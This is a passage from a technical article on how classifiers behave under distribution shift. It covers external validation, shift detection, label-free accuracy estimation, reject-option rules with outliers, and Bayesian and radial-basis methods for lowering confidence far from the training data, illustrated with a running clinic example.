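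The degradations were synthetic, and some were extreme. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark built from real changes of place, sensor and date. Such models lose roughly 15 to 20 percent on it. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders, so their figures apply to linear probes on frozen networks, which they describe as the dominant way of using these encoders.

### A new country and a new exam

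Medical researchers have long distinguished internal validation, which uses patients from the same source as the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from elsewhere. Sangkaew, Cracknell Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children*, did both for models that predict which children with dengue fever will go into shock. They trained the models on 2,245 confirmed cases in Vietnam and tested them on 524 in Thailand. One model was a logistic regression on four blood measurements. The chance that it ranked a child who went into shock above one who did not (its AUROC) was 0.789 in cross-validation on the Vietnamese data and 0.677 on the Thai data.

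The probabilities deteriorated more than the ranking. The calibration slope is the factor by which to multiply a model's log-odds, before adding a constant, so that they match the outcomes. It was 0.942 in Vietnam, close to the ideal of 1, but 0.531 in Thailand. The log-odds were spread almost twice as widely as the Thai outcomes justified, so the difference in risk between children with high predicted risk and the others was smaller than the model predicted.

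It is hard to say how much of this comes from a different mix of patients and how much from a different relation between blood values and shock. All the confirmed Thai cases were in hospital, compared with 45% of the Vietnamese ones, and hospital patients may be harder to tell apart because the mild cases are missing. An analysis within Vietnam supports this explanation. For a broader outcome that also included moderate plasma leakage, the AUROC of a similar model fell from 0.741 to 0.648 when the researchers considered only hospital patients.

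A model's internal score is not a reliable upper limit on its external score, because models sometimes do better on external data. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (2026), a systematic review, tabulates seven studies with both internal and external AUROCs. In five of them, no external figure exceeded the internal one. One study had a slightly higher external figure in a small group of children. In the remaining study, a model with an internal AUROC of 0.720 scored 0.577 on one external group and 0.798 on another.

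Researchers also train linear probes on the activations of language models, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained logistic regressions on the activations of four small open models to recognise whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. The mean AUROC was 0.775 on held-out questions from the same exam collection. They then changed one aspect of the data at a time.

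| Change from the training data | Mean fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Same questions in other writing styles | 0.10 |
| A second exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| A third exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

The probes did little better than chance on MedMCQA. Rewriting its questions in the style of the training exam did not help. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, though they did not test this directly. A check that covered only specialty and style would have missed this drop in performance, which was the largest. The probes' probabilities, however, were badly calibrated even on held-out questions from the training collection, so ordinary validation would have revealed that problem.

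Other researchers disagree about how well such probes transfer. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of factual errors on one question-answering collection and tested it on others, with AUROCs mostly between 0.72 and 0.88. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found near-random results in a similar test. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, not all of them linear, and concluded that favourable reports tend to come from tests on data fairly similar to the training data.

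Their results also include a real parallel to the two ways the clinic's diseases might behave. Two probe designs were tested on finding unreliable short answers from one language model, with scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Both scored 0.63 when their training data matched the test data. After training on data from a different kind of task, one scored 0.35 and the other −0.27, which is worse than chance. A developer who had only the matched scores would have had no reason to prefer either design.

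### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

Labels for the test data are often expensive or slow to arrive, but the inputs are usually available once a classifier is in use, and they are enough to detect a mismatch. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, describe a simple method. It mixes equal numbers of training and test inputs, trains a second classifier on half of the mixture to predict each input's source, and measures that classifier's accuracy on the other half. If the training and test inputs come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat 50% except by luck. With 1,000 inputs in the second half, an accuracy above about 52.6% would occur by luck less than one time in twenty.

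In the earlier example, the best such classifier would call every input in the region a test input and everything else a training input. It would be right about 80% of the time, so a small sample would be enough to raise the alarm. (Its probabilities would also provide the weights for reweighted validation. Inside the region, the chance that an input came from the test data is 0.60/0.61, which corresponds to a density ratio of 60.)

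But the second classifier's accuracy would still be 80% if the first classifier made only 1% errors inside the region, which would make the shift harmless. The second classifier learns from inputs alone, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the first one labels them correctly. Rabanser and colleagues found an easily detected but harmless shift in photographs of objects taken from new angles. Sangkaew and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind to tell Thai patients from Vietnamese ones, and it scored 0.84, against 0.5 for guessing. That score confirms that the two groups differ, but the researchers needed the Thai outcomes to show that the dengue model performed worse.

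A larger mismatch does not necessarily do more harm. Mishra and colleagues also tried their probes on 84 questions that members of the public posted online. By every surface measure, these questions were further from the training data than either of the other exam collections. Yet on the two larger language models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.680 and 0.695, well above their results on MedMCQA.

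The test can also miss a small but dangerous group. If outliers make up 1% of test inputs and the rest match the training data, even a perfect source classifier is only 50.5% accurate, and the accuracy test would need about 27,000 inputs for an even chance of detecting the outliers. In Rabanser and colleagues' own comparison, on two standard image collections, a different test did best overall. It compared the probabilities that the original classifier gives to training inputs with those it gives to test inputs. This test can miss outliers too, since patients with the third disease and ordinary marker levels would leave those probabilities unchanged. All these tests assess a batch of inputs, so they do not identify which individual inputs are unfamiliar.

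*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) tries to detect only harmful shifts. It trains further classifiers to agree with the original one on the training data and disagree with it on the test inputs. If they disagree much more often on the test inputs than on new inputs from the training distribution, the training data do little to constrain predictions on the test inputs. This is a sensible warning, but it measures how wrong the classifier could be rather than how wrong it is. The paper adds that the method may fail when the original type of model is so flexible that the training data leave it underdetermined.

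### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods go further and estimate the accuracy itself. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this is impossible in general. Even someone who knew the full training distribution, including labels, and the full distribution of test inputs could not work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without assumptions that determine P(y | x) for the test data. Knowing P(y | x) is enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy and building that classifier are equally hard.

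Comparing covariate shift with label shift illustrates the difficulty, as does an invented example with a single yes-or-no input. In the training data, half of the patients have a disease. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, so 60% of all X-rays have one. The classifier predicts disease when there is a shadow, and it is wrong for 20% of these patients. When the classifier is put into use, only 36% of X-rays have a shadow.

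Under covariate shift, a quarter of patients with a shadow are still healthy and an eighth of those without one are still ill, so the error is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%. Under label shift, shadows are rarer because only 10% of patients now have the disease. As before, 30% of healthy patients have a shadow and 10% of ill patients don't, so the error is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. The unlabelled X-rays are identical in the two cases, so no method can use them to estimate the error correctly in both.

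Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical method, average thresholded confidence. If the model gets 2% of held-out training data wrong, the method sets a confidence threshold that 2% of those inputs fall below. The estimated error on the test data is the share of test inputs below that threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates for newly collected photographs were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for estimates made by averaging the model's confidence.

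The method did less well when the test photographs showed familiar classes but included subtypes that were absent from training. Across four such collections, its average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 percentage points. It still beat the alternatives, but an estimate that is off by 18 points could make a poor classifier look acceptable.

The error estimate counts any confident prediction as correct. If every patient in a ward had the third disease and a temperature of 41 °C, with marker levels spread like those in the clinic's records, the clinic's model would have the same range of confidence there as on its own patients. The estimated error would be 2.3%, but the true error would be 100%.

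More recent papers have not removed this obstacle. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), existing estimators take all their evidence from the model under test, which becomes less reliable when the data shift. The paper's method consults a second, more broadly trained model, which helps only to the extent that this model works well on the new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most work in the field relies on strong assumptions about the source of the change, commonly that P(y | x) stays the same. Standard theoretical bounds on test error include a term for how well a single rule could fit both the training and test labels, and *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that one generally cannot estimate this term without test labels.

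*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone deploying a classifier state what kind of shift they expect, and label a sample of real test inputs if they can't justify an assumption about the shift. A small sample can expose a large failure. In the example with a validation error of 1.4% and a test error of 24.4%, the classifier would make about 12 mistakes on 50 labelled test inputs, when you would expect fewer than one from the validation error. The result applies only to the mix of inputs in the sample, so the clinic would need a new sample if it started treating its feverish patients instead of sending them to a hospital.

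## Why is rejecting low-confidence predictions not enough?

A clinic can let its model abstain on doubtful patients and have a doctor see them instead. Developers usually set a minimum confidence below which the model abstains. Under the right conditions, no other rule does better, and it catches patients who fall between two known diseases. But it would usually accept the prediction for the patient with the fever, because the model's 98% confidence is above most thresholds.

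### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1, an abstention costs c, and a right prediction costs nothing. If the model's posterior probabilities are correct, its most probable label for an input x is wrong with probability 1 − confidence, so that is the expected cost of predicting. Abstaining costs c whatever the label turns out to be. It is therefore cheaper to abstain when

$$1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)>c$$

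or, in other words, when confidence is below 1 − c. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after the author of a 1970 paper on it. If an error costs the clinic as much as ten referrals to a doctor, c is 0.1 and the model should abstain below 90% confidence. With two classes, confidence never falls below 50%, so if c is above 0.5 the model never abstains.

Many users can't state c, because a missed diagnosis and an hour of a doctor's time have no common unit. They can instead aim to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate among the answers under a limit, or to make as few errors as possible while answering a fixed share of inputs. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as a known c, with a different threshold, apart from the treatment of ties.

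In the worked example, where the two classes have means of 0 and 3, a model with c = 0.1 abstains between x = 0.77 and x = 2.23, which contains about 21% of inputs. Its error rate on the remaining inputs is 1.6%, compared with 6.7% for a model that always answers. The average loss per input, including a loss of c for each abstention, falls from 0.067 to 0.034.

At x = 1.5, halfway between the two classes, the model's confidence is 50%. It abstains there if c, the cost of having a person check the input divided by the cost of a mistake, is below 0.5. At x = 10, where almost no member of either class lies, the model's estimated chance of error is 8×10⁻¹², so it would abstain only if c were below that. Raising the confidence threshold would not help, because a threshold high enough to reject x = 10 would also reject everything between −7 and 10, including practically every member of both classes.

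### What the rule needs

The derivation of Chow's rule assumes correct posterior probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which makes sense if a model overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of another. More training data doesn't always correct the probabilities. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a model restricted to straight boundaries will stay wrong in places if the true boundary is curved.

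Chow's rule also requires that an input have the same chance of each label in the test data as in the training data. How often the input occurs makes no difference, since the derivation considers one input at a time. The rule therefore remains optimal under covariate shift if the probabilities are correct for the inputs that have become common. This condition may well not hold, because those may be the inputs with the fewest training examples. After label shift, a developer can restore the rule by adjusting the probabilities for the new class shares. A new class causes a deeper problem, because 1 − confidence is no longer the chance of error.

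### Adding outliers

Let r(x) be the probability that input x is an outlier. Every prediction on an outlier is wrong, and a prediction on any other input is wrong with probability 1 − confidence. The model should therefore abstain when

$$r(x)+\bigl(1-r(x)\bigr)\bigl(1-\text{confidence}\bigr)>c$$

If r(x), the chance that x is an outlier, is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which accepts a prediction when its confidence is at least 1 − c. Otherwise the minimum confidence rises to (1 − c)/(1 − r(x)). At c = 0.1, a prediction for an input with a 5% chance of being an outlier is accepted only if its confidence is at least 94.7%. If that chance exceeds 10%, the classifier abstains even at 100% confidence.

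To find r(x), suppose that outliers make up a share ε of the test data and have density G(x), and that the other test inputs follow the training distribution P. Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is an outlier:

$$\frac{r(x)}{1-r(x)}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{G(x)}{P(x)}$$

These odds depend on the share of outliers and on the density ratio G(x)/P(x), and a posterior over the known labels determines neither. The ratio still contains the factor of about 80 trillion that cancelled out of the feverish patient's posterior. Suppose that one patient in a million is an outlier, and that this patient's reading is as common among outliers as a marker level of 13 at 37 °C is among ordinary patients. The odds that the patient is an outlier are then about 80 million to one, but the posterior is still 98%.

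We can add the broad third class, which made up one input in a thousand, back to the two-class example. At c = 0.1, the model still abstains between 0.77 and 2.23, and it now also abstains above 6.76 and below −3.75. The extra abstentions affect fewer than one in 10,000 members of the two known classes. As before, the exact share of outliers matters little. If they made up one input in a billion, the upper limit would rise only to about 9.5.

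*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves a more general result, with separate costs for rejecting a familiar input, rejecting an outlier, and predicting on an outlier. The best rule always adds a multiple of the density ratio to the expected error on the known classes. The result reduces to the formula above when every abstention costs c and every prediction on an outlier costs 1.

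A user can again replace the penalties with limits, such as accepting at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of outliers. The best rule then no longer depends on ε, but it still requires the density ratio. In a synthetic test with these limits, Franc and colleagues found that no threshold on the expected error alone could satisfy both. Thresholding the density ratio alone met both limits, with an error rate of 15.7% on the accepted familiar inputs. Combining the expected error and the density ratio reduced that error rate to 13.3%.

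### When outliers get the highest confidence

*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can give high confidence to inputs from new classes, even when those classes resemble the known ones and the model's posterior probabilities are exactly right. For example, an input might have a 60% chance of belonging to a new class, a 38% chance of belonging to class 1 and a 2% chance of belonging to class 2. A perfect model of the known classes would give class 1 a probability of 38/40, or 95%. Chow's rule accepts this prediction at c = 0.1, although it has a 62% chance of being wrong.

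In another of their examples, the known classes are equally likely at every input. Confidence is then the same everywhere, so any threshold accepts all inputs or rejects all of them, even if the chance of a new class varies between inputs. They also simulated four clusters of points and treated one as a new class. Points in that cluster received clearly higher confidence than points in the other three, so raising the threshold would reject the familiar inputs first.

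These examples prove that there is no general guarantee, but we can't infer from them how often real outliers get high confidence, because that depends on the data and the network.

### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

Engineers separated the two reasons for abstaining long before neural networks became common. According to *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012), Dubuisson and Masson first proposed in 1993 to reject an input when its density across all the known classes is below a threshold. This is called distance rejection, as opposed to the ambiguity rejection of Chow's rule. With three neighbouring classes, ambiguity rejection excludes inputs in the middle, where the classes meet, and distance rejection excludes inputs beyond their outer edges.

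*On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) applied both kinds of rejection. The training data came from only two converters, a new one and one that had aged to the legal emission limit, because ageing converters on a test bench is expensive. The program rejected a reading as ambiguous if confidence was below 70%, and as distant if its density was below 0.02.

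Most converters in use are between new and worn out, so their readings can be far from both sets of training data. Distance rejection alone doesn't distinguish a half-worn converter, which is still legal, from one that is worse than the legal limit. Boatas and colleagues therefore defined a region for each case and treated it as an extra class with uniform density. They had not yet measured false alarm rates, so the paper describes the design more than it shows how well it works.

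The extra classes also make clear the assumption behind a density threshold. If G(x) is the same everywhere, r(x) depends on x only through P(x). The inputs with the lowest density are then the most likely to be outliers, so distance rejection ranks inputs correctly. But if the outliers cluster near a known class, as patients with a similar new disease might, a density threshold will accept many of them. Density also depends on the scale of measurement. Replacing the marker level with its logarithm can change which of two patients has the lower density, but it doesn't change the density ratio.

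Using two separate thresholds also misses some cases that the combined rule catches. Suppose c is 0.1, confidence is 94%, and the chance that the input is an outlier is 6%. Each risk is 6%, which is below c, but together they give an 11.6% chance of error, so the model should abstain.

### Estimating the missing term

Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the confidence and the density ratio, then plug both into the optimal rule. The confidence comes from the classifier. A developer with only training data can replace the density ratio with the score from an existing detector of unfamiliar inputs.

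A developer who also has unlabelled inputs from actual use can do something closer to the theory. The test distribution is a mixture, Q(x) = (1 − ε)P(x) + εG(x), so

$$r(x)=1-(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A second classifier, trained to tell training inputs from test inputs, provides an estimate of P(x)/Q(x). To estimate ε, the share of outliers in the test data, Narasimhan and colleagues use inputs that they assume no outlier resembles. For such inputs G(x) is zero, so Q(x)/P(x) equals 1 − ε. If outliers make up 10% of the test data, these inputs are 0.9 times as common in the test data as in the training data. An input that is nine times as common in the test data as in the training data then has a 90% chance of being an outlier. In their experiments, Narasimhan and colleagues used a random sample of held-out images from the known classes, so the estimate of ε depends on the outliers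 looking different from those images.

The table shows the risk for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested on equal numbers of familiar images and outliers. Accepting an outlier counted three times as much as an error on a familiar image. The risk is averaged over all answer rates, and lower is better.

| Outliers | Confidence alone | Plug-in rule, training data only | Plug-in rule, with unlabelled inputs from use |
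|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.221 |
| Places | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.199 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.218 |

The last column shows results when the unlabelled inputs included the same kind of outlier as the test data. When the unlabelled outliers were instead random images from elsewhere, the risk on house numbers rose to 0.289, only slightly lower than when rejecting by confidence alone.

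A poor estimate of the density ratio can be worse than none. On ImageNet, where Narasimhan and colleagues used no unlabelled inputs, the plug-in rule in the middle column beat confidence on five of eight kinds of outlier and lost on three. A version with a different substitute for the density ratio lost on all eight. The plug-in rules also barely improve on confidence when outliers are rare. When only 1% of the CIFAR-100 test images were outliers, confidence alone scored between 0.063 and 0.065 and the plug-in rules between 0.062 and 0.065. Errors on familiar images then account for most of the risk, unless errors on outliers carry far more than the threefold weight used in this test.

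In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) accept an input if the ratio of its density among inputs the classifier gets right to its density among those it gets wrong is high enough. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no rule that rejects the same share of right predictions accepts fewer wrong ones. This ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the chance that the prediction is right. If there are outliers, that chance is (1 − r(x)) × confidence, so this approach gives the extended rule again. Heng and Soh also prove that confidence alone is optimal if it equals the chance of being right at every input. A 98% confidence on an outlier violates this condition because the chance of being right there is zero.

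They estimate the ratio without outliers. They run the classifier on labelled training data and divide the examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. For a new input, they use the network's internal features to compare its distances to the nearest examples in each group. Their best results came from adding the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores.

Neither part measures how far an input is from all the training data. If an input's features are far from both groups, the two distances are nearly equal and their ratio is close to 1, which doesn't necessarily lead to a rejection. In a ReLU network, the margin grows without limit along almost every ray, so the combined score can accept an input that is far enough out. However, Heng and Soh report that their scores also did best on several collections of new classes, so this problem may matter little for ordinary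 photographs.

### Confidence against distance on familiar images

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether it is safer to replace confidence with distance, or always to use both. The test used a network trained on CIFAR-10 that classified 92.92% of the 10,000 test images correctly. The distance score measured how far an image's 512 internal features were from the average for the predicted class. The study compared this score with confidence, with entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes), and with two logistic regressions that combined these scores to predict errors.

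For each score, Gogulapati then looked for the threshold that let the classifier answer the most images while keeping the error rate among its answers below 5%. A threshold qualified only if a statistical upper bound on that error rate, computed from labelled calibration images, was below 5%. The bounds held jointly with 95% confidence for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of calibration images.

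| Score | AUROC for detecting errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Answer rate, 250 calibration images | Answer rate, 1,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | none qualified | 62.0% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | none qualified | 80.6% |

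Adding distance to the confidence score made it worse, especially among the most trusted predictions. Gogulapati suggests that confidence already contained much of the information in the distance, and that the rest was mostly noise for this purpose.

The result fits the extended rule because every test image belonged to one of the ten classes, so r(x) was always zero and Chow's rule needed no second term. Gogulapati stresses that, despite the name ShiftGuard, the study included no outliers or shifted images. It also used a single training run and a simple distance measure. The result is a good reason to keep using confidence for ambiguous inputs, but it provides no evidence about how well distance detects unfamiliar ones.

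### Where confidence still works

Confidence can be too high everywhere and still be useful, as long as wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Heng and Soh measured how well confidence ranks predictions on a scale where 0 means that every wrong prediction ranks below every right one and 1 is the average score of a random order. For a strong image classifier, confidence scored 0.256 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.266 when they mixed in newly collected photographs of the same classes, and 0.319 when they mixed in sketches. The margin did better in all three cases, scoring 0.161, 0.168 and 0.197. On product reviews, the score for confidence worsened from 0.368 on familiar data to 0.401 under covariate shift.

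With corrupted images mixed in, the score for confidence improved to 0.215. A mixed test set contains easy ordinary images and hard corrupted ones, and confidence can score well by separating these two groups, so the improvement doesn't show that corruption makes confidence more reliable.

Confidence can also remain useful for ranking predictions when a model has less visual evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave an older Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. With up to 18 frames per video, a confidence threshold reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, while the answer rate fell from 98.7% to 63.7%. When Ortiz cut the evidence to six frames, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as a sign that it did not track the missing information. Yet the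 same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, though the model answered only 53.7% of the questions.

The same confidence threshold won't necessarily give the same error rate after every shift. Under severe shifts, confidence can also fail to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones, as it did for the satellite images under thick cloud.

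## Can a classifier be made unsure far from its data?

A confidence threshold would catch the feverish patient if the model's confidence fell towards 50% as patients became less like those in its records. Chow's rule would then reject unfamiliar inputs as well as ambiguous ones, and the clinic would not need a second score. An ordinary logistic regression can't become less confident in this way, but a model fitted or built differently might.

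### Averaging over plausible weights

The clinic's weights are estimated from a limited number of patients, and slightly different weights would fit the records almost as well. These alternatives give similar probabilities for patients like those in the records, but for patients very unlike them, small differences in the weights add up to large differences in the log-odds. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should therefore average its output over all plausible weights instead of using only the best-fitting ones.

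Bayesian logistic regression makes a classifier unsure far from its training data. The modeller chooses a prior, a distribution over the weights, before seeing any data, then uses Bayes' rule to update it with the training labels. The updated distribution has no simple formula, so the modeller usually replaces it with a bell curve centred on the best-fitting weights, called the Laplace approximation. The curve is wider in directions where changing the weights worsens the fit less.

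The log-odds for an input are a weighted sum, so they follow a bell curve too. Call its mean s and its variance v. MacKay's approximation to the averaged probability is

$$P(y=2\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-s'}},\qquad s'=\frac{s}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

MacKay called this "moderation". It moves every probability towards 50%, most strongly where the log-odds are most uncertain. It never changes the predicted label, because s′ has the same sign as s.

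The table applies the formula to the clinic. It uses the true weights in place of fitted ones, the usual large-sample formula for the variances of the fitted weights, and a prior too wide to noticeably affect the results.

| Patients in the records | Confidence at marker 13, 37 °C | Confidence at marker 13, 41 °C | Limit as the marker level rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.6% | 72.7% | 99.1% |
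| 1,000 | 97.9% | 92.4% | 99.99996% |
| 10,000 | 98.2% | 97.6% | all but 4×10⁻²¹ |

With 100 records, the model would abstain on the feverish patient at c = 0.1, which requires 90% confidence, but with 1,000 records it would not. The extra records show more precisely that temperature doesn't help to tell disease 1 from disease 2, so the model is more confident at 41 °C. But all of those records come from patients with ordinary temperatures. The averaging accounts for uncertainty about the weights of a linear model, but not about whether the log-odds stay linear at 41 °C or whether the patient has a third disease.

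### Where the confidence levels off

The last column follows from the geometry of a ray. At x = tu, the mean of the log-odds is t(w·u) + b, so it grows in proportion to t. Any error in the slope w·u is also multiplied by t, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to t as well. Write z for the slope divided by its standard error. For large t, the two growth rates cancel and

$$s'\to z\sqrt{8/\pi}\approx 1.6\,z$$

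Confidence therefore levels off below 100%, at about 96% for z = 2 and about 99.8% for z = 4.

MacKay's formula is an approximation, and the exact average over the bell curve is easier to interpret. Far enough from the training data, every plausible model gives one class or the other a probability close to 1. The average is then the share of plausible models that predict the winning class, which is 97.7% for z = 2 and 99.997% for z = 4. So averaging lowers confidence there only to the extent that plausible models predict different classes.

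For a feature that separates the classes, quadrupling the number of records doubles z, the slope divided by its standard error, because the standard error halves while the slope stays the same. With 1,000 records, the clinic's marker has a z of about 9, so averaging barely lowers the classifier's confidence at an absurdly high marker level.

Temperature is different because its true weight is zero. Its fitted weight is due entirely to chance, so z rarely falls outside −2 to 2 however many records the clinic collects. When the nurse typed 370 instead of 37.0, ordinary logistic regression estimated a 10⁻²⁹ chance of error. With 1,000 records, the weight of 0.2 in that example is only about 0.4 standard errors from zero, and the averaged model's confidence is 66%. Averaging therefore works well against extreme values of features that were useless in training, but badly when the model relies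 on the feature.

### Neural networks with uncertain weights

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for two-class ReLU networks, whose confidence would otherwise tend to 1 along almost every ray. If the weights have a bell-shaped distribution and MacKay's formula supplies the probability, confidence tends to a limit below 1. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough. The limit is then at most

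$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-B}},\qquad B=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}}$$

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the last layer's average weight vector and λ is the smallest variance of those weights in any direction.

A bound below 1 can still be very close to 1. If ‖μ‖ is 5 and λ is 0.01, the bound is within about 2×10⁻³⁵ of 1. The actual limit may be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

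In experiments the method did better than this bound suggests. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of similar classes and tested them on random noise multiplied by 100. For a pair from CIFAR-10, average confidence on the noise was 98.9% for the ordinary network and 50.6% for the one with an uncertain last layer. Average confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. Part of the reason is that a wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, and the researchers chose the prior's width partly by how unsure it made the network on random noise. The test inputs were the same kind of noise on a larger scale, so the test favoured the method.

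The theorem covers only two-class problems, and results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, treating the last layer's weights as uncertain reduced a ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. The same change left a ten-class digit network at 99.9%, but treating the weights in all layers as uncertain reduced its confidence to 55.6%. On real unfamiliar images, the gain was small. When confidence was used to distinguish CIFAR-10 test images from house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

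### When the plausible models agree

Researchers often average in other ways, such as by training several networks from different starting points or by randomly switching off units at prediction time. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared four neural-network methods, including these two, with two statistical methods that do not use neural networks. They generated the data themselves, with two classes and two measurements per point, so they knew the true probabilities everywhere. The training data thinned out beyond about 20 or 30 units from the centre, and the researchers tested the methods at distances of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units.

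All six methods were fairly well calibrated on familiar inputs. Far from the training data, the ReLU networks gave almost all points a probability close to 0 or 1, and their reported uncertainty was usually close to zero. This fits the argument about rays. If every network in a group slopes the same way, their average is as certain as they are. The two statistical methods were a Gaussian process, which stayed near 50%, and a mixture model, which began near 50% but drifted towards certainty as the training set grew, probably because of numerical errors.

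In the outer parts of one dataset, however, the networks' extreme answers almost matched the true frequencies, while the two statistical methods stayed too close to 50%. Grefsrud and colleagues explain that no estimate can both match observed frequencies and return 50% where evidence is scarce. For example, if the only observation is from class 1, the observed frequency of class 1 is 100%, but a modeller who initially considered all frequencies equally likely would put the chance of another class 1 at two thirds. A 50% answer far from the data is therefore best read as a sign that evidence is lacking, not as a forecast that half of such inputs belong to each class.

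Their study used only three simple datasets and did not include the Laplace approximation, so it does not contradict Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem. It does show that a method with a Bayesian justification can still give highly confident predictions far from its training data.

Averaging predictions over different sets of weights should help most when training data are scarce, because many sets then remain plausible. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* by averaging predictions from 500 sampled sets of weights. They scored each image by how evenly the probabilities were spread over the classes.

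| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 digits | Clothing | 0.524 | 0.831 |
| 5,000 digits | Clothing | 0.793 | 0.942 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.827 | 0.834 |

With 500 digits, the averaged network also classified more digits correctly, 92.6% compared with 84.2%, so some of its advantage may come from being a better classifier. With 5,000 digits, the two accuracies were within a percentage point, but averaging still helped a lot. Averaging made hardly any difference for the photographs, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and the unfamiliar images looked much more like the familiar ones.

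Computation is a further problem for large networks. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, argues that Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers" at scale. A realistic distribution over millions of weights takes a lot of computation, and a crude one has little advantage over a single set of weights. The thesis proposes varying the weights only in directions that leave predictions on the training data unchanged, at least for small steps. Any disagreement between the resulting networks on a new input then reflects something the training data did not determine. The thesis reports state-of-the-art calibration and out-of-distribution detection for large models, with manageable memory use.

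### Scores that fade with distance

Averaging leaves the mean of the log-odds growing with distance. A radial basis function network prevents that growth. It stores training examples x_i and computes the score of class k as

$$\ell_k(x)=\sum_i a_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

Each stored example adds to the scores of nearby inputs but adds almost nothing to the scores of distant ones. An input far from every example therefore has scores close to zero, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

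Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored example, and let A be the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients, summed over the examples. The lead of any class over another is at most A·e^(−γr²), so every probability is within δ of 1/K whenever

$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\delta)}$$

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and δ = 0.01, this distance is 2.9. If A were 10,000 times larger, the distance would rise only to 4.2. Suppose the clinic measures distance in standard deviations and stores 1,000 records. The feverish patient is nearly five standard deviations from the nearest record, so the network would give each class a probability of almost exactly 50%.

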